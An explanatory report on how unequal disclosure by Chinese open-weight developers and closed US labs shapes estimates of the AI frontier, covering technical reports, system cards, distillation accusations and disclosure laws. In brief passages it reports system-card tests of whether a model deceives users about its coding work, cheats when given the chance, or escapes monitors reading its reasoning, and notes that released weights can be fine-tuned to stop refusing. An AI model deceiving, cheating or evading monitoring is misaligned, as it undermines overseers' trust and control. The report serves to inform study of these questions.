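# Open Chinese Technical Reports and Closed US Labs: How Unequal Disclosure Affects Estimates of the AI Frontier

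## Open weights, closed models and the meaning of a frontier

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers post many of their strongest models online for anyone to download, often with a paper on how they built them. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and publish little about how they trained them. Anyone trying to work out how advanced AI is, what it costs to build and who leads therefore has better information about the Chinese models than about the American ones, which are some months ahead on most measures.

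That information can also mislead, because developers choose which models to publish. Even a full account of one model doesn't show whether its developer has a better, undisclosed one.

### The basic terms

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they hold most of what the model has learned. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, then run, test and modify the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send the model requests and receive answers. American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Their customers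 can measure what these models do but don't have access to the weights.

Anyone can download open weights, but most individuals can't run a model as large as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Its page on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes. Running the model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which companies and well-funded research groups can afford.

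Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, a model uses all its weights to process every token. Many Chinese developers instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many separate blocks of weights (the experts) and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes: its total parameters, or weights, determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token, determine how much arithmetic it does per token.

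Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is a good example, because Alibaba put both sizes in the name of the file: Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones, or about 4%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), gave the breakdown when Alibaba opened the weights in August. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 experts, of which the router picks 10 for each token, and one shared expert also runs every time. (Ten out of 512 is only 2%. The active share is higher largely because other parts of the network, such as the attention layers, run for every token.)

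Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. It depends partly on the model's number of active parameters, which determines how much compute each training token takes. Outsiders can work out this number from the files of an open-weight model, but for a closed model they must rely on the developer's figure or guess.

Developers also publish two kinds of document. A technical report explains how a developer designed, trained and tested a model. A system card describes a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, usually without training details. Chinese developers mostly write technical reports and the leading US developers mostly write system cards, which explains much of the difference in disclosure.

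### How open is an open model?

The word "open" causes a lot of confusion. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, uses "open source" throughout but acknowledges that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Landay argues that releasing the weights is only "open distribution" and doesn't make a model open, because someone who downloads it still can't see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does.

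A developer can release a model's weights, describe its training recipe, or share the training data and code themselves. The recipe covers the architecture, the amount of data, and the methods and the order in which the developer applied them. With the data and code, another group could in principle repeat the work. Stanford HAI's own standard is "Open Science", the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tooling and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. Very few developers meet it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a survey of Chinese open-weight models, describes release as a gradient from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download, and calls the sharing of data and training code uncommon.

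Most of the well-known Chinese releases include the weights and part of the recipe. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the weights, a technical report and key pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Landay argues that American and Chinese labs alike let people run their models but come nowhere close to letting them check or rebuild them. That seems right about data but a little harsh on Moonshot about the recipe, since a report and training infrastructure are more than most US labs offer for their best models. The next section examines how much such reports contain.

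Each kind of disclosure helps answer a different question. Weights let outsiders test what a model can do and see how big it is, but they reveal very little about what it cost to train. Estimating that cost requires the training recipe, above all the number of training tokens. Without the training data, even a good recipe may not show where a model's abilities came from, such as whether it was trained on the test questions or on the outputs of another company's model.

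In late 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw Chinese developers moving toward permissive licences. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT License and Alibaba had released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both standard licences that allow nearly any use. For the largest 2026 models, however, the developers wrote their own licences, Moonshot for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen team for Qwen3.8. This makes little difference to capability estimates, since researchers can still download and test the models, but businesses have slightly less freedom to use models described as "open".

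### Who builds what in late 2026

The leading US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their current flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, are all closed.

The Chinese field is more crowded. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the company's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned to predict text. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous with R1 in January 2025. Its running list of releases (DeepSeek, 2025) now includes V4-Pro, which became generally available in August 2026, and two versions of V4.1-Flash from September and October. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will not publish the weights of models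 in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Tencent launched Hunyuan 4 this autumn, and Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, lists it alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro in a flurry of Chinese releases. MiniMax launched a new flagship, M4, in early December, according to TechNode. Z.ai makes the GLM models, and Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance, StepFun and several others also develop models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly.

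It is tempting to turn this into a rule that China is open and the US is closed. The rule fails in both directions.

Several American developers release open-weight models, but no US frontier lab opens its best model. Meta popularised the release of weights with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama's weights and architecture. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, an open-weight family well below its flagships in capability. Google also has an open-weight family, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, publishes the Nemotron models with much of their training data. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), part of a regular round-up of open models, gives Nemotron as an example of a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so even an open model's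 nationality can be somewhat unclear. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, is probably the most open developer of any significant size. It has released its OLMo models with weights, training data and code, which is more than Moonshot or DeepSeek have released with theirs.

Chinese companies do not open all their models. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Stan contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but the contrast is loose because Alibaba had first opened a Max-class model only three months before, with Qwen3.8. Alibaba promised smaller open versions of Qwen4-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), and in early December it released one with 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth of the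 flagship's size. Google and OpenAI also give away smaller models and sell access to their largest ones.

Several Chinese developers have released the weights of the best model they had announced at the time, while none of the three leading US labs now does so.

### Three things "the frontier" can mean

A country's AI frontier can mean its best open-weight model, its best released model (open or closed), or its best internal model, which is the strongest one any of its developers has working, whether or not the public knows it exists. People talk about the frontier without distinguishing these meanings.

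Which of these one picks can change who is ahead. Meinhardt and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between models' answers, as it stood on December 4, 2025. Among open-weight models China was far in front: 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American entry. Among all released models, the top closed systems from Google, xAI and OpenAI edged out the best Chinese ones, though by so little that the leaderboard listed them as tied. (Developers can game leaderboards of this kind, as the same survey warns, so the exact order deserves little weight.)

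By October 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best released model had become small on at least one measure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer flagships since.

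A model can also move from one category to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro was an internal model until October 23, and Moonshot had already trained and tested it while outsiders still treated K3 as the company's best. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its API that day and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that they were out, so the model had been released but not open-weight for nearly two weeks.

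Even among released models, it can be hard to tell which is best. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, but in its own charts, as Stan relays them, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot and Alibaba also reported different scores on this test for the American model Claude Opus 5.5, with 66.4% in Moonshot's launch post and 59.6 in Alibaba's charts. Differences in how each company ran the test could easily explain that gap, but at nearly seven points it is larger than many of the differences that people use to rank countries.

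These are problems that more testing can fix. The internal frontier is harder, because outsiders have nothing to test. It is also the one that most observers really want to know about, since it shows how far a country's research has got and which models its labs can already use to build the next ones. DeepSeek's new policy is interesting here because it applies to models the company has developed but not released. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek sorts them, risk area by risk area, into three levels:

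- L1 models are weaker than the strongest current open-weight models.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight models but fall short of the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels.
- L3 models match or exceed those frontier models, and DeepSeek may decide not to release them.

DeepSeek distinguishes between the open-weight frontier and the released frontier, and it has a procedure for models that reach the released frontier but are kept internal. This procedure weakens the assumption that the public will soon be able to download whatever models DeepSeek has, though it is not evidence that such an internal model exists.

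A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Call the months by which the best released Chinese model trails the best released US model the public gap. Call the months by which a country's best unreleased model is ahead of its best released one its internal lead. Then the gap between the two countries' best internal models is:

internal gap = public gap + US internal lead − Chinese internal lead

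Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public gap is six months, that US labs have models five months ahead of anything they have released, and that Chinese labs have models two months ahead of their own releases. The internal gap is then nine months. If the two internal leads were swapped, it would be three. A lab's internal lead falls to about zero when it releases its best model, then grows again as it trains the next one. Outsiders can measure the public gap by testing models, but not the internal leads.

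## What Chinese technical reports state and what they leave out

Most of what outsiders know about how Chinese labs train their models comes from the labs' own technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers DeepSeek's current generation of models, is more than 50 pages long, and much of it is detailed enough for engineers elsewhere to copy. Comparing it with DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 shows what the company has since stopped disclosing.

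### The V4 report, item by item

DeepSeek describes two models, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion with 13 billion active. The company trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion. Pro has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which the router picks six for each token. DeepSeek also gives the width of each expert, the number of attention heads and the settings of its new attention design, which compresses the model's record of earlier tokens so that the model can handle a million tokens at once.

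The training settings are just as exact. An optimizer is the algorithm that determines how the weights change after each batch of text. DeepSeek used Muon, a recent optimizer, for most of the network and AdamW, an older one, for the rest, and it gives the settings for both. The learning rate controls how large the changes are. For V4-Pro it peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, stayed there for most of the run and fell to a tenth of that by the end. The batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least 350,000 weight updates. DeepSeek started with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million.

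For a competitor, the most useful pages may be the ones on what went wrong. Large training runs suffer from loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. DeepSeek had them with V4, traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, and found that going back to an earlier copy of the model didn't stop them from returning. It found two fixes:

- **Anticipatory routing.** The router picks experts using a slightly older copy of the network's weights, which breaks a feedback loop between the router and the experts. This adds about 20% to the running time, so DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a spike and turns it off again later.
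- **Clamping.** DeepSeek caps certain values inside the experts at 10.

The company admits that it doesn't properly understand why either fix works.

After this first stage, DeepSeek taught V4 different skills separately and then merged them. It made more than ten specialist models, each for a field such as mathematics or coding. For each specialist, it trained a copy of the model further on a smaller set of good examples (fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scores well.

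DeepSeek merged them by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the "on-policy" version, the student writes an answer itself. At each point in that answer, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the relevant specialist, and pulls the student's closer. DeepSeek minimises

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

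where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are (it is zero when they match) and wᵢ is the importance that DeepSeek assigns to specialist i.

An engineer could implement this from the description, but DeepSeek doesn't list all the specialists or give the values of wᵢ, the number of fine-tuning examples or the amount of reinforcement learning. These omissions matter more now that post-training can account for most of the difference between two releases, as it did for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

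DeepSeek is even vaguer about its training text. It lists broad categories (mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers) and says it filtered out batches of auto-generated web pages. It doesn't name any websites, publishers or data suppliers, or say how much of each category it used.

DeepSeek's V4 report is surprisingly frank in places. DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and only 52% gave an outright yes. The report also estimates how many months V4 trails the closed frontier, and its author list marks ten people who have left the company.

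### What DeepSeek stopped publishing

Outsiders have quoted three facts from the V3 report ever since it came out. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this sum excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

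The V4 report does not give the chip type, GPU-hours or cost in its sections on pre-training, infrastructure, post-training and evaluation, or in its appendices. It also omits the size of the cluster, which the V3 report put at 2,048 chips.

The *DeepSeek-V4* report discusses chip makers in one passage, which describes a way DeepSeek developed for chips to exchange data while they compute. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference (running a finished model). The tests show that DeepSeek can run at least part of V4's software on Huawei chips, but they aren't evidence that the company trained V4 on them.

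Other passages point to Nvidia hardware. For example, DeepSeek describes splitting the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, among "SMs", Nvidia's name for the processing units in its GPUs. So DeepSeek probably did much of the training on Nvidia hardware, though nothing in the text shows which GPU model it used or how many.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this before release, but gave no public evidence. A report without chip names is to be expected if the official was right, but also if DeepSeek used older chips that it bought legally and saw no benefit in discussing them. The omission therefore does little to show which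 chips DeepSeek used.

### Kimi, Qwen and GLM

Moonshot at first published less than DeepSeek, but later published a great deal. It put Kimi K3 on its API on July 16. In the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), it promised the weights by July 27 and left further details of the training to a later report. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the number of active parameters as undisclosed and estimated it at 50 billion. This equals K3's 2.8 trillion parameters multiplied by 16/896, the fraction of its experts that process each token. The abstract of the later report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave the number as 104 billion, so using the earlier estimate to calculate K3's training compute would have given about half the correct figure.

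The Kimi K3 technical report has 47 pages. One walk-through, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, covers K3's attention design, its method for balancing work among the experts, and its post-training. Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model, much as DeepSeek had done. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes across training and evaluation. These are isolated virtual machines in which a model can practise using a computer.

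Moonshot also released six engineering repositories under standard permissive licences, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes / Oratis that checks each item against its public page. Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot seems to have become less open about quantities. Its report *Kimi K2* (2025) put the training data at 15.5 trillion tokens, and InfoQ (2025) relayed that the company trained K2 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s. Neither the K3 abstract nor the walk-through gives a token count, training chip or cost. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot's testing environment for K3 included Nvidia's H200 and chips from other vendors. As with V4 and Huawei, this is about testing, and Moonshot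 may have trained the model on other chips.

Alibaba's best-documented Qwen generation is Qwen3, an older one. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which adapts a small Qwen3 model to 3D printing, summarises how Alibaba trained the family. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, starting with general text, moving on to science and code, and finishing with long documents.

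Z.ai's report, *GLM-5* (2026), discloses that the company released GLM-5 anonymously before announcing it. The model appeared under the name Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

The table compares the main quantities. "Absent" means the item appears nowhere in the report. "None known" means only that the developer is not known to have published a figure.

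| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Pre-training tokens | Training chips | GPU-hours and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | Nvidia H800 | 2.788M hours, $5.576M |
| Qwen3, largest version (2025) | 235B / 22B | about 36T | none known | none known |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | Nvidia H800 | none known |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744B / 40B | 28.5T | none known | none known |
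| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | absent | absent |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8T / 104B | none known | none known | none known |

Only the first row is complete, and it is the oldest. The impression that Chinese labs routinely publish what their models cost to train rests largely on V3.

### Which omissions are sensitive

The developers don't explain why they leave things out, so any account of their motives involves some guessing, though some omissions are easier to explain than others.

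Data sources are sensitive for legal and commercial reasons. A list of books and websites would help copyright holders sue, and a list of paid suppliers would help competitors. Disclosing sources might also reveal whether a developer had used text from another company's model.

Chinese companies have political reasons not to name the Nvidia chips they use. Naming a restricted chip would invite a US investigation, and even legal Nvidia chips are slightly embarrassing to advertise because the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese hardware. By contrast, Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek had trained V4 the same way, it would have had good reason to say so, so its silence is mild evidence that it didn't.

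GPU-hours help outsiders work out how many chips a company has. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days, so someone who knew only the GPU-hours and the dates of the run could have worked out the size of the cluster. Many people also took the $5.6 million figure for the whole cost of developing V3, despite DeepSeek's caveat. A company might reasonably leave a cost figure out of its next report to avoid another such misunderstanding.

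None of these reports gives the developer's total research spending, which includes failed runs, small experiments and salaries. DeepSeek describes V4's loss spikes but doesn't say how many there were, how much computing time they wasted or whether it abandoned any runs. Moonshot reported that K2 had no loss spikes, but that applies only to the final run, not to the experiments before it. The labs probably leave this information out for commercial reasons, since a record of failed ideas would save competitors money. For estimates of a lab's spending, the missing research total is a bigger gap than the missing cost of the final run.

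The V4 report includes no safety testing. It evaluates the model's knowledge, reasoning, coding, search and writing, but not whether it could help someone carry out an attack. Moonshot did test K3's hacking ability, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary of the K3 report in the newsletter ArXivIQ. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that involved taking over an operating system's kernel.

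DeepSeek may have run similar tests without publishing them. Its new risk policy requires it to sort unreleased models by capability, which would be difficult without testing. It may also see a technical report as a document for engineers, where safety results don't belong. In either case, DeepSeek has published less about V4's dangers than about the learning rate used to train it.

### Distillation from US models

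The most disputed omission is the source of the fine-tuning data. US companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of training their models on the outputs of American models, in violation of their terms of service.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House of Representatives' committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect model outputs. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

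Anthropic's evidence is the most specific. It said it had matched IP addresses and other details of the requests to the labs, and in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution, much as they have to trust DeepSeek's token count.

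Chinese officials rejected the accusations, while the companies said little in public. DeepSeek had given its fullest answer earlier, in material accompanying its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said that the data for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added any. This is plausible, because the web contains a lot of text from ChatGPT. But it concerns only the base model, and the American accusations are mostly about post-training.

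The newer reports don't settle whether the models were trained on text from Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek and Moonshot both write at length about distillation, but only from their own specialist models. Any text from Claude or ChatGPT would most likely have been in the fine-tuning examples used to train those specialists first. DeepSeek calls its examples high-quality and specific to each field, but doesn't say who or what wrote them. In one table of coding results, it notes that it included other companies' models only for evaluation, but that note is about the table and isn't a denial that it trained on their output.

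DeepSeek's account of grading is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers against written criteria, so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used written criteria for V4, with its own model as the judge, but it doesn't explain where the criteria came from.

If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.005% of V4-Pro's training data. That is far too little text to replace pre-training, but fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 for R1, so the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would have been a substantial resource. Even if the accusations are entirely true, most of the credit for these models could still belong to the people who built them.

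Nvidia distilled DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron, so Chinese labs are not the only ones that distill competitors' models. The American complaint differs because it involves alleged fraud, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

If Chinese labs do rely on outputs from American models, their published recipes are incomplete. Another group could follow the V4 report exactly and get a worse model because it lacked those outputs. Some Chinese progress would also depend on what US companies release, which would make a large, secret Chinese lead less likely.

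### What the weights can and cannot confirm

An open-weight release lets outsiders check some of what the developer reports. For example, *Kimi K3*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, lists the structure of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It marks which facts come from Moonshot's description and which come from config.json, a settings file released with the weights.

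According to that file, K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 routed experts each. Each expert consists of three 3,584 by 3,072 matrices, or about 33 million parameters. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly all of the 2.78 trillion that Moonshot reports. The attention layers, shared experts and other parts make up the rest.

The same arithmetic shows why the early estimate of K3's active parameters was wrong. The 16 routed experts that process each token have about 49 billion parameters across the 92 layers. The estimate in effect left out the other 55 billion or so, which are mostly in the attention layers and shared experts. Once Moonshot had posted the files, readers could easily have caught a false parameter count.

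Outsiders can also retrain a downloadable model and test how it behaves. The 3D-printing researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on texts from their field. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) compares the energy use of dozens of downloadable models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. Nobody outside Google or OpenAI could directly measure the energy use of those companies' closed models.

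The advantage of open weights is greatest in tests of dangerous abilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI and cyber security, discusses a simulated multi-step attack that K3 completed once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The closed models were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off. Those safeguards run on the developer's servers, so outside testers need the developer's cooperation to switch them off. As soon as K3's weights are out, both testers and criminals can run the model on their own machines and even fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

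The weights reveal much less about how a model was trained. They don't record which chips were used or what the electricity cost. They contain traces of the training data, but these are hard to interpret. Soon after the release of DeepSeek-V3, for instance, users found that its outputs sometimes identified it as ChatGPT. This could have come from deliberate distillation or from web pages containing ChatGPT's answers, and the weights don't show which.

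Outsiders can partly check what a report says about methods. Nobody can confirm from the weights that DeepSeek trained V4 as it describes, but competitors can try the methods. Moonshot built K3's attention layers and expert routing partly on designs that DeepSeek published with V2 and V3, which is good evidence that those designs work.

Readers can't check training quantities, such as the number of tokens, from the size of the released weights file. The file would be the same size whether DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on 25 trillion tokens or 45 trillion.

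## What US labs disclose about their models

US labs used to publish their training details too. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's parameter count (175 billion), its training tokens (300 billion) and its compute. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld all three, along with details of the hardware, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

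One graph in that report shows how carefully OpenAI drew the line. The company wanted to show that it could forecast GPT-4's performance before training had finished. It trained much smaller models, using 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the model's final prediction error, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. But OpenAI scaled the graph so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which lets readers see that the forecast worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 took.

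OpenAI attached a long system card on the model's risks to the GPT-4 technical report. Since then, the leading US labs have mostly followed this pattern, writing a lot about risks and very little about training.

### Three current examples

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's data and training in about one page. More than 20 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and about 28 more cover how easily a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI tested whether Astra respects restrictions, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and whether it cheats when testers deliberately give it a chance to during a hard hacking problem. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also ran their own tests.

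The newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar structure. OpenAI compares the model's biological, cyber and AI-research abilities with its High and Critical risk thresholds. The card also has a section on how OpenAI uses the model internally, which DeepSeek barely covers in its V4 report. OpenAI still gives no parameter count, token count or training compute for its flagship models.

Anthropic's cards are similar. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does make clear that the two names refer to one model with different safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the previous version's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods. Little has changed since. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the latest card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers the training summary, which has no meaningful differences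 from earlier ones, in one sentence.

The same card is far more informative about what the model can do. In one trial, Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 for difficult research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results people got with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

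Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed its next biological threshold, and he disputes its conclusion that the model stayed below one of the autonomy thresholds. The complaint about clarity seems fair, because readers get a lot of data but have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what the data mean.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which predates Gemini 4, summarizes the model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance. The company publishes the full results of its risk evaluations in separate safety reports. Google is slightly more open than OpenAI about model design. It has disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model trained on Google's own chips, but not how large the model is.

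Google has also published late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to report on its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was coming, and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that it still hadn't appeared. Google published the card later in April.

### Safety testing in Chinese reports

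Chinese labs publish much less testing for dangerous capabilities than US labs do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported by July 2025. Anthropic had reported at least ten biological and chemical weapons evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, over 16 pages, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Anthropic's evaluations included a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a bioweapon.

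DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 that September in the material accompanying its *Nature* paper, after the journal's reviewers asked for more information. The tests mostly concerned harmful or biased answers and attempts to trick the model into giving them, rather than whether R1 could help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek's later V4 report omitted safety testing. Moonshot's hacking tests of Kimi K3 are more like the American ones, but they cover only one of the dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic test for.

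Chinese developers do some safety testing that they don't publish. Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must submit a safety assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of the services it has registered but not the assessments, which focus heavily on political and other prohibited content.

US labs have gaps in their safety reporting too. They concentrate on catastrophic risks and misbehaving models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier model developers rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

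### What the law requires

US labs published safety information voluntarily until January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Releasing a model weeks before its safety document, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably break the law.

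SB 53 does not require developers to publish parameter counts, token counts or training compute, and it lets them redact trade secrets. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public has no right to see the incident reports or the summaries.

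The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more about training, but little of it publicly. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data, including the web domains they took the most text from. They must also prepare technical documentation that lists the model's parameter count, training compute and energy use. The European Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation but must keep it confidential, so it could have figures that outsiders can only estimate.

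Open-weight developers don't have to prepare this documentation if they use a free, open-source licence and publish basic facts about the model. They lose the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The best-known Chinese models are probably too small for the Californian law. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that gives

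6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

which is just below the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one (post-training would add to it). Moonshot has not published a token count for Kimi K3, but at 104 billion active parameters it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in pre-training, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro. SB 53 therefore probably widens the difference between the two countries' disclosures. It makes US labs publish more about risk, and it doesn't make anyone publish more about training.

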